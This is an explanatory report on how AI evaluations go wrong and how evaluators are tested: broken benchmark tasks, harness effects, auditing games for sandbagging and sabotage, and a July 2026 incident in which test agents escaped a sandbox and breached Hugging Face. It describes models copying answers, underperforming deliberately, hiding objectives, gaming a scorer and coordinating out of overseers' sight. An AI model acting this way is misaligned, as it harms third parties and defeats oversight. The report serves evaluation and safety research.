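After an earlier audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the project's files, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same way, so the true number may be higher.

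By then, the best score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers'. The top model therefore passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests cover so little of the requested feature that a model can pass with an incomplete repair. The agents gave this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). If a model could pass all of these, the limits would rise to 76.7% and 75.4%. Even then, the top model passed at least 26 or 36 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed the detail that the tests required, remembered the original repair, or looked it up.

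Some models probably looked up answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Cursor, which makes programming software, measured the effect with one model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max. According to a summary of the study by Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, the model had retrieved the repair from that history or the web in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

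The two findings are consistent, though the first looks much worse. Tasks for which the model had looked up the repair accounted for about 55 points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer look repairs up. If nothing else changed, it could solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. Restricting web access may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, so even the 14 points may overstate the effect of copying.

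An 80.3% score on this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret. Loosening the strict tests would raise it, but tightening the weak ones and blocking access to the answers would lower it. The 70% that remains after subtracting the broken tasks from 100% is not a real upper limit on scores.

### Repairing FrontierMath

Epoch AI repaired its FrontierMath benchmark instead of abandoning it. The benchmark is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes several days. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. In a notice dated May 11, 2026, on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right, but promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

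The corrected version appeared a month later. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, noticeably more than the review had flagged in May.

Small errors have large effects on a test like this. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader gives one point if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. If the answer key has a wrong sign, every model that solves the problem loses the point. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of them. If all 19 errors made the answer key wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62%.

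Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models on the new version, while their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led both parts at the time, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. A faulty benchmark can give roughly the right ranking and still badly understate what the models can do. For decisions about dangerous capabilities, a model's level of ability usually matters more than its ranking.

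Corrections can also change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before other researchers revised the test, and second from the top afterwards. This is probably because the models answer nearly every GSM8K question correctly, so a few bad questions can decide their order.

Epoch AI still offers the old version of FrontierMath, which lets readers see how much of a model's apparent progress came from the correction. But outsiders can examine only 12 of the 338 remaining problems. The rest are secret, so outsiders have to rely on Epoch AI to check them for mistakes.

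### Correcting the analysis

Evaluators sometimes have to correct a published result even when every task is sound. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 with a larger set of tasks and moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, UK AISI's framework. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring, though the intervals are wide enough that real changes could fall within them.

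METR left out the other 19 models for several reasons. Developers had withdrawn some from public use, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The longer evaluators wait to rerun old models, the more of these gaps they will have. METR deals with the gaps by listing both versions on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, where it also publishes its analysis code and raw data.

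Two months after the release, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that penalises extreme values when fitting a curve to data. Fixing it reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR links this sensitivity to saturation. As models complete more of the available tasks, choices in the analysis affect the result more.

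A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If the longest tasks in the test take four hours and the model completes 80% of them, then h = 4 × 4^(1/β). For a β of 1, the time horizon is 16 hours. For a β of 0.8 it is almost 23 hours, and for 1.2 it is less than 13. The model's results on the four-hour tasks are the same in all three cases. What differs is how far the curve has to extend beyond the data before it reaches 50%. For an older model that completes half of the four-hour tasks, h is four hours whatever the value of β.

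Longer tasks would reduce the dependence on β, but they take time to build, and people take longer to complete them to provide a comparison. METR's progress report for February 2026 describes even the expanded version as nearly saturated.

### Two harnesses, two scores

Changing the harness can affect a score more than any of these corrections. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which does not depend on the developer, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during long tasks.

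Both scores are valid. The foundation treats the 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other developers' models, because all of them are tested with the same harness. The 99.9% better shows what the model can do with software designed for it, which someone assessing a dangerous capability would need to know. If a table put one developer's result from a tailored harness beside another's from the standard one, readers would credit the model with a difference of up to 37 points that came from the software.

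### Linking scores from different versions

After a test is corrected, people still want to know whether this year's model is better than last year's. If last year's model is still available, evaluators can rerun it on the corrected version. If not, they can compare the two models using the questions that appear in both versions and the Rasch model, a statistical model of test responses.

The formula depends only on the difference θ − z, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The zero point of each version's scale is therefore arbitrary, and evaluators use the shared questions to align the two scales. Suppose these questions have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale and −0.2 on the new one. Since the questions are the same, the new scale is 0.7 lower, and evaluators add 0.7 to every ability and difficulty on it. A new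 model with an ability of 1.1 then has an ability of 1.8 on the old scale. If last year's model had an ability of 1.0, it would have a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1.0, and the new model would have a 69% chance.

Shared questions can link two versions of a test only if they are as hard as they were before. In FrontierMath, the 203 problems that Epoch AI neither corrected nor removed could be used. The 135 corrected problems are unsuitable, because a problem that was impossible under the old answer key has a different difficulty under the new one. Contamination is harder to notice. Old questions have had the most time to leak into training data, and if a shared question has leaked, new models find it easier and the calculation counts this as greater ability.

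The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to whole benchmarks. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from many models' scores on many benchmarks. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, using other models' scores to link their benchmarks.

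The index is useful because a single benchmark only separates models whose abilities are near its difficulty. On a benchmark with α = 1 and D = 0, models with abilities of 4 and 5 would score 98.2% and 99.3%, a difference that is hard to tell apart from noise. On a benchmark with the same α and D = 4, they would score 50% and 73%. As long as some models produce informative scores on both benchmarks, evaluators can retire the easy one without losing the older results.

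One drawback is that an old model's score can change even if nobody reruns it, because new data change the estimates for the benchmarks it was tested on. Epoch AI's tables put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. That change is tiny, but it means readers should compare scores within one edition. The method also assumes that a single number describes a model well. If a model is much better at mathematics than at programming, its place on the index will partly depend on which benchmarks people happened to run.

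### AI agents that build and repair tests

AI systems already help find errors. They flagged problems for Epoch AI and investigated tasks for OpenAI, whose agents were more cautious than the engineers and found fewer broken tasks. In a smaller trial, Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. GSM8K is an easy case, because current models can solve nearly all of it and most of its errors were in the grader.

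Building a good test from scratch is harder. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents this job. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and another $100 for trial runs. It had to write at least 100 questions on programming, professional work and reasoning, along with grading rules. It could try its questions on four models and see those models' scores on six established benchmarks. The researchers then froze each test, ran it on 13 models and compared the results with those from 14 benchmarks, including eight whose scores the agent had not seen.

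The first measure of agreement is the share of pairs of models that the new test puts in the same order as the established benchmark. A test that gives every model the same score gets 50%. The established benchmarks disagree with one another, so no single ordering could get more than about 91%. Grok 4.7 came first on this measure, with 75%. The second measure, a concordance score with a maximum of 100, also takes account of how close the scores are. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure with 22.8, followed by Grok 4.7 with 22.6.

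The researchers also made a simple test by drawing 120 random questions from 16 public sources, with the number from each source fixed. It put 68% of the pairs in the right order. On the same twelve models, four of the eight agents that completed the task did better and four did worse. Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 beat the random test by about eight and six points. The other two beat it by less than one point, which is too small to mean much with one attempt per agent and only twelve models to rank. On the concordance score, seven of the eight agents did better than the random test.

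The agents did make sensible repairs. GPT-6 Astra wrote a task that called for a memo about business performance, and a trial answer lost one of its 12 points for omitting an average completion time. The agent found that it had left that figure out of the question's requirements, and added it. OpenAI's engineers found the same fault in SWE-bench Verified, where tests checked for work that was not in the description. GPT-6 Astra also loosened a grading rule that required one particular design for a cloud system when the question left the choice open.

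The agents' checks missed other faults. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a question that asks how many letters something contains and also gives the required answer. Claude Fable 5 built a test so expensive that the assessment budget ran out after 20 of 39 scores. In GPT-6 Astra's spreadsheet tasks, 46 of 96 responses hit the length limit before giving a final answer. Yet these tasks contributed more than almost any others to the test's agreement with the established benchmarks on professional work. They probably measured partly whether a model could finish within the limit.

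Scoring rules mattered as much as the questions here too. Grok 4.7 wrote 20 questions on professional work and adjusted their weights to match the few scores it could see, which gave six of them about 94% of the weight. Zhang and colleagues rescored the same answers with equal weights. The share of pairs in the right order stayed at 76% on the twelve models, but the concordance score rose from 22 to 37, so the questions were better than the original weighting had shown.

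All these results measure success by agreement with established benchmarks. One of the 14 benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, so an agent whose test lacked that benchmark's faults could score lower for disagreeing with it.

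## How evaluators themselves are tested

When an evaluator finds nothing wrong with a system, the system may be sound or the evaluator may have missed something. One way to learn how often evaluators miss things is a planted-fault trial, in which they examine systems with deliberately created faults. AI researchers often call this an auditing game. A proficiency test instead compares several laboratories' measurements of the same system.

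### A trial at UK AISI

In 2025, UK AISI had one of its teams plant a fault for another to find. The fault was hidden underperformance, where a model does worse on a test than it could. A developer that trusted the test result might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

In the final game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people chose the tests and prepared five models, two that underperformed and three that were benign. A blue team of the same size played the evaluators. It had the models, their test results and a weaker model that it knew to be sound, but it did not know which models were faulty or how the red team had made them. The rules barred it from comparing the five models with one another, because a real evaluator often has only one new model to examine.

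The blue team estimated the probability that each model was underperforming. To win outright, it had to assign at least 90% to each of the two faulty models and no more than 50% to each benign model, so it could not win by suspecting every model. A referee also had to find its evidence clear.

After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models, and the only model it thought fit for release was one of the two faulty ones. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, when it was also allowed to train the models, it got two of the five right, the same score it would have got by calling every model faulty.

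The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that reading models' answers and questioning them worked poorly for detecting models that deliberately underperformed. Measuring the models' internal activity was more promising but raised false alarms. Training a model on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The paper also notes that the promising methods need deeper access to models than outside evaluators often get.

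Afterwards, both teams studied what the blue team could have done better. The blue team had run out of time to try the training method on two of the tests and one of the benign models. Doing so would probably have caught the second faulty model and cleared that benign one. Taylor and colleagues rightly add that success by people who already know the answers is weak evidence of what a blinded team would achieve.

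### A trial at Anthropic

A trial at Anthropic went much better, but the models' faults were easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that the company runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. A human auditor then studied the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly.

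The agent would have failed on its own, because its summary reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly one by one, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The auditor caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic learned which step of its procedure needs repair, as well as whether the procedure worked.

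Random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that three were saboteurs. The auditor was Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. This makes the trial realistic for this procedure, but it provides little evidence about how other auditors would do.

### Human teams and AI agents

Both trials borrowed their design from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. In that exercise, human teams investigated a model whose objective was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. The researchers had also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams found it. The exercise shows that teams can differ, but because it tested only one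 fault, it can't show what share of faults any team would find.

Expert auditors are scarce, and people cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent given the same problem solved it in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents in a further step raised this to 42%. Anthropic researchers had developed the agent using this problem, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar one.

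AuditBench includes many more faults. Its 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four versions. An AI agent investigates each version and succeeds if any of its ten guesses at the planted behaviour is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation as its only tool, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

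The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2%. Planting the same behaviours differently can therefore more than double an evaluator's detection rate. Some tools that helped on the easy models made the agent worse on the hard ones, so an evaluator who practises on one type may pick the wrong tools for another.

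### How many faults a trial needs

Suppose an evaluator finds all n planted faults. If its true detection rate is d and the faults are independent, the chance of this result is dⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of d at which that chance falls to 5%:

d = 0.05^(1/n)

With no misses, the bound is 74% for ten faults and 95% for 59. A single miss raises the number of faults needed for a 95% bound to 93.

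Anthropic's auditor found all three saboteurs, which puts the lower bound on its detection rate at 37%, so it could still miss more than half of such saboteurs. UK AISI's blue team found one of two faulty models in each phase, which is compatible with any detection rate from 3% to 97%, but its false alarms were more informative.

Testing an evaluator repeatedly on the same flaw adds much less information than testing it on new flaws. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted a flaw in 24 of these, such as an underestimate of the risk for one group of patients. The auditor examined each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. However, the three runs on a model always agreed, so the trial contained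 only 24 independent results. Liu and Yang correct for this and give a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. Treating the 72 runs as independent would have given 88% to 99%.

Extra evaluators can also add less than one would expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model from reliability engineering to show why. With probability γ, something the auditors share, such as the AI model that runs their tools, makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that k auditors all miss the fault is

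γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

If γ is 10% and q is 20%, a single auditor misses 28% of faults and three auditors together miss 10.7%. Three independent auditors who each missed 28% would together miss only 2.2%. Adding more auditors of the same kind can never bring the combined figure below 10%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured γ or q for AI evaluators. A planted-fault trial could help estimate them if the organisers published which faults each evaluator missed, as well as how many.

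### Counting false alarms

GPT-6 Astra's 96% looks less impressive because a reader of its audit would still have to find the serious flaw in a long list of reported problems. It listed about 11 checkable problems per run, and 60% of them failed a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance, when they expected no more than 10% to fail. A later analysis showed that most of the failures were real irregularities that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

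False alarms are a greater problem in real work than in a trial, because real faults are usually rarer than planted ones. Suppose an evaluator flags 90% of faulty systems and 20% of sound ones. In a trial where half the systems are faulty, 82% of its flags are correct. If only 5% of systems are faulty, it flags 45 of the 50 faulty systems in every thousand and 190 of the sound ones, so only 19% of its flags are correct.

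Detection rates are hard to interpret unless the trial includes sound systems. All of AuditBench's models have a planted behaviour, and the agent auditing them is not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. *EnvOS* (2026), on auditing AI agents that operate computers, recommends reporting four outcomes separately: faults the evaluator catches, faults it accepts as clean, cases where it reaches no proper verdict, and sound cases it rejects. The cases without a verdict matter because an evaluator can improve its apparent accuracy by declining to judge hard cases.

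### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A planted-fault trial measures how well evaluators find the kind of fault that was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted faults may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training on one behaviour changes a small part of the model in a way that tools can detect. Taylor and colleagues suspect theirs may be unusually hard to find, because the red team trained the models directly to underperform. They think a model that underperformed for its own reasons might have to reason about when to do so, and evaluators could catch it by reading that reasoning, but it could also be harder to catch if it adapted to their efforts. Nobody yet knows whether planted-fault trials overstate or understate how well evaluators would find faults that nobody planted.

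The results also depend on who plants the faults. In EnvOS, the researchers who had built the auditing system wrote many of the faults after seeing how it worked. They acknowledge that the resulting figures are useful for diagnosing the system but are not an unbiased estimate of its detection rate. Having a separate team write the faults avoids this problem, although that team can still misjudge what real faults look like.

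Experts can check whether a planted flaw is reasonable. *Tampered ML* (2026) took experiments from published papers and inserted a flaw into each design. Human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. This can weed out trivial or disputed flaws, but it doesn't show how often researchers make such mistakes.

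The most realistic trial would use faults that arose naturally. When a developer discovers a fault in a model, it could keep the faulty version and give it to evaluators who have not heard about the problem. This would still leave out the faults nobody has noticed, which matter most.

A failure in a planted-fault trial is easier to interpret than a success. An evaluator that misses a fault others find easily has a weakness, whether or not the fault is typical, but finding every planted fault shows only that the evaluator can find faults of those types.

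### Proficiency tests

Laboratories that measure blood samples or water quality take proficiency tests, and AI evaluators could do the same. Several laboratories run the same evaluation on the same model, and an organiser gives each of them a score:

z = (laboratory result − reference value) / accepted spread

The accepted spread is the standard deviation that the organiser considers normal among competent laboratories. By convention, a z beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a z beyond 3 means the laboratory should find out what went wrong. If the reference value is 62% and the accepted spread is two percentage points, a laboratory that reports 67% has a z of 2.5.

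A competent laboratory will sometimes get a warning by chance. If errors follow a normal distribution, z falls outside ±2 about 4.6% of the time and outside ±3 about 0.3%. Among ten competent laboratories, the chance that at least one gets a warning is about 37%.

The accepted spread has to allow for variation that no laboratory controls. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that identical reruns changed whether one model's answer was correct on 8% of questions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. That would be 40 questions on a 500-question test. If each is equally likely to change in either direction, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 questions. Dividing by √2 gives the standard deviation for a single run, about 4.5 questions or 0.9 percentage points. An accepted spread well below one point would therefore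 penalise laboratories for random variation, and a spread of ten points would pass nearly all of them.

The reference value is harder to choose for an AI evaluation than for a water test. The organiser of a water test can prepare a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody knows the true score of a new AI model. The organiser could use the median of all the results, but if most laboratories make the same mistake, a laboratory that avoids it gets a poor z-score. A partial solution is to have experts agree on the right grades for a set of saved transcripts, then give every laboratory the same transcripts to grade.

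The organiser also has to decide whether to prescribe the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with two legitimate harnesses. If two laboratories reported these scores and the accepted spread was three points, the higher-scoring laboratory would have a z-score of 12.4 relative to the other. The organiser can prescribe a harness to test whether laboratories can follow the same procedure, or let them choose their own to test how good they are at elicitation, in which case the laboratory with the highest score may well be the best one.

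### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have run three joint exercises that resemble proficiency tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, a pilot that the US, British and Singaporean institutes led before the network's first meeting in San Francisco. They tested one model to start working out good practice for international testing.

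The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, aiming for a better, shared way to test models across many languages, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise dealt with AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

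The institutes wanted to align their methods, which does not require scoring each laboratory against a reference value. A disagreement between laboratories helps with this only if they can trace its cause. If a model appears less safe in one language than in another, it may behave differently in the two languages, the translation may have changed the question, or one laboratory's grader may be stricter. The laboratories can check the last explanation by grading the same answers. For agents, they would also need to compare tools, token budgets and the number of attempts.

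The network's 2026 guidance on automated evaluation suggests common starting points for some choices that laboratories might otherwise make differently, such as how many tasks to set aside for tuning. It is not yet known whether such guidance brings their results closer together. The three exercises cannot show a trend because the subject changed each time. The institutes could find out by repeating an old exercise with a new model and checking whether the results differ less than before.

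### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, and published the results in parallel that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which covered flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. Anthropic ran them with some of the safeguards around the models switched off. OpenAI (2025) said the exchange helps ensure that each company's models face new and challenging scenarios.

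The exchange could also help each company find flaws in its own tests. A company usually writes its tests while observing its own models, so the tests may be too closely fitted to how those models behave. For example, an automated grader that has learned to recognise one model's style of refusal may misjudge another's. Such mistakes are easier to see when the tests are run on a rival's models.

The two sets of tests produced some similar results. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Because the companies developed their tests separately, this shared finding is less likely to be due to a quirk of one company's tests.

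But nobody had a full list of the faults in these models, so the exchange could not measure what share each company missed. If the companies repeat it, each could include one model with a planted fault and a sound one that looks equally suspicious. A single planted fault would reveal little about the detection rate, but a company that missed it would have a specific failure to investigate.

### Requalifying evaluators on unseen systems

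An evaluator that passed a trial last year may not be able to assess this year's models. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo examined six models from three developers for deception and sabotage between February and July 2026, though it declined to formally assess one. Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had seen before. An evaluator whose last trial used models that rarely recognised tests would have had no evidence that its methods still worked.

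*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) reports tests of an automated reviewer run with four different AI models in turn. The models all caught between 89% and 100% of one class of planted flaws, but they differed substantially in how often they flagged sound documents. An evaluator who replaces the model behind an automated reviewer may therefore get many more false alarms, even if the detection rate hardly changes.

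These findings suggest testing evaluators at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, with a shorter test whenever they change their main tools. Suppose each full round contains ten faulty and ten sound systems. To pass, an evaluator must find at least eight of the faults and suspect no more than two of the sound systems. An evaluator who finds 90% of faults and suspects 10% of sound systems would pass 86% of the time. One who finds only 60% of faults, with the same rate of false alarms, would pass 16% of the time. Allowing a second attempt on new systems raises these figures to 98% and 29%, so the organiser has to weigh the risk of failing good evaluators against that of passing weak ones.

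UK AISI's trial gives a rough idea of the cost. Its blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, a round with 20 systems would take 960 hours, about half a working year for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, each evaluator would spend $96,000, excluding computing and building the systems. Anthropic's auditor needed only 24 minutes per model, or eight hours for 20 systems, because an agent had done most of the work and the saboteurs weren't hiding. The cost therefore depends mostly on how well hidden the faults are. Cheap rounds would leave out the faults that evaluators find hardest.

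A round with 59 faulty and 59 sound systems, enough for a lower bound of 95%, would take more than 5,600 hours at UK AISI's rate. Organisers could instead combine results from smaller rounds. Six rounds with ten faults each would provide 60 faults, but would take three years at two rounds a year. By then the evaluator's staff and tools would have changed, and the models examined in the early rounds would no longer be in use.

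Each system can be used to test an evaluator only once, and perhaps can be used for only one round in total if evaluators talk to one another. AuditBench's models are better suited to practice than to qualification because anyone can download them and read what is wrong with them. After each round, evaluators should learn which faults they missed and have time to study them, as the teams at UK AISI did, so that the trial improves evaluators as well as ranking them. Organisers should also vary how they plant the faults, since an evaluator could pass on AuditBench's easiest type of model and fail on its hardest.

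Developers could supply the most realistic systems for these tests. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on real records of work inside Anthropic, which no outsider could have obtained. But a developer might choose faults that are easy to find, to make a friendly evaluator look competent, and the developer would also learn which faults evaluators cannot find. Government institutes have less reason to favour a particular evaluator, and UK AISI has already built test models of this kind from open models. Academic groups can do this too, although open models may differ from the most capable commercial systems.

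A reasonable compromise would be for several developers to submit faulty and sound versions of their models to a government institute. The institute would add some of its own, choose which to use and not reveal which were faulty until the round ended. Evaluators would work on the developers' computers or in a sealed environment, because a deliberately faulty copy of a leading model could do real harm if it escaped. Evaluators would also need an incentive to pass, such as legal accreditation or payment for accurate reports.

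## How real use and incidents become new tests

People can only plant faults they have already thought of. Failures in real use can reveal others, but turning a failure into a lasting test takes several steps. Someone has to report it, and someone else has to decide how serious it is (triage). Investigators then look for the cause, reproduce the failure and write a test case. Evaluators run the test on later models and retire it once it stops being useful.

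Information can get lost at every step between an incident and a new test. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the airline doesn't offer. If the customer complains without including the conversation, nobody can reproduce the mistake. Even with the conversation, an engineer may not know which version of the model was running or which policy documents it used. And if the engineer writes a test for that one question about refunds, the developer may fix only that answer.

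*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) examined the records of four urban-planning AI projects that had involved the public. The records described people's contributions mostly in prose and rarely linked them to specific changes in the systems. Mushkani proposes a ledger that would connect each report to the change it led to and to a test that evaluators could rerun on later versions. The idea is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it improves the systems.

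### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report adds that an automated alert on June 27 led security staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need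 to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or realise how important it was. They rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, four days before the attack began.

People at OpenAI had seen the important facts but had not put them together during triage. OpenAI says that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security team may see a message board on a server as a technical fault to repair, while a safety researcher sees it as evidence that agents will work together without being asked.

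Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

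On July 19, a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its own servers. It found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The two companies connected their investigations through these two credentials and the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records, which neither could easily have done alone. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

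### Two accounts of the cause

OpenAI and METR published separate reports on August 26. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the attack. Agents looked for ways to cheat, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee found in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack.

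METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting that weakness. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

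In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI also discusses the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, but calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. What a new test should measure depends on which explanation matters more. If the agents were mainly looking for answers, evaluators should test whether a model looks up answers it isn't supposed to see. If they were mainly trying to fool the scorer, evaluators should test what a model does when it predicts that an honest attempt will fail.

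Both investigations found that impossible tasks played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of this difference may be because agents that could not solve their task probably worked for longer and had more chance to find the board.

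METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That would be 269 to 359 tasks, but only 198 had never been solved by any model. If the estimate is right, models had received credit for about 70 or more tasks that they solved in some other way, which is possible when a scorer checks only the flag. The faulty tasks may have inflated earlier scores as well as contributing to the attack.

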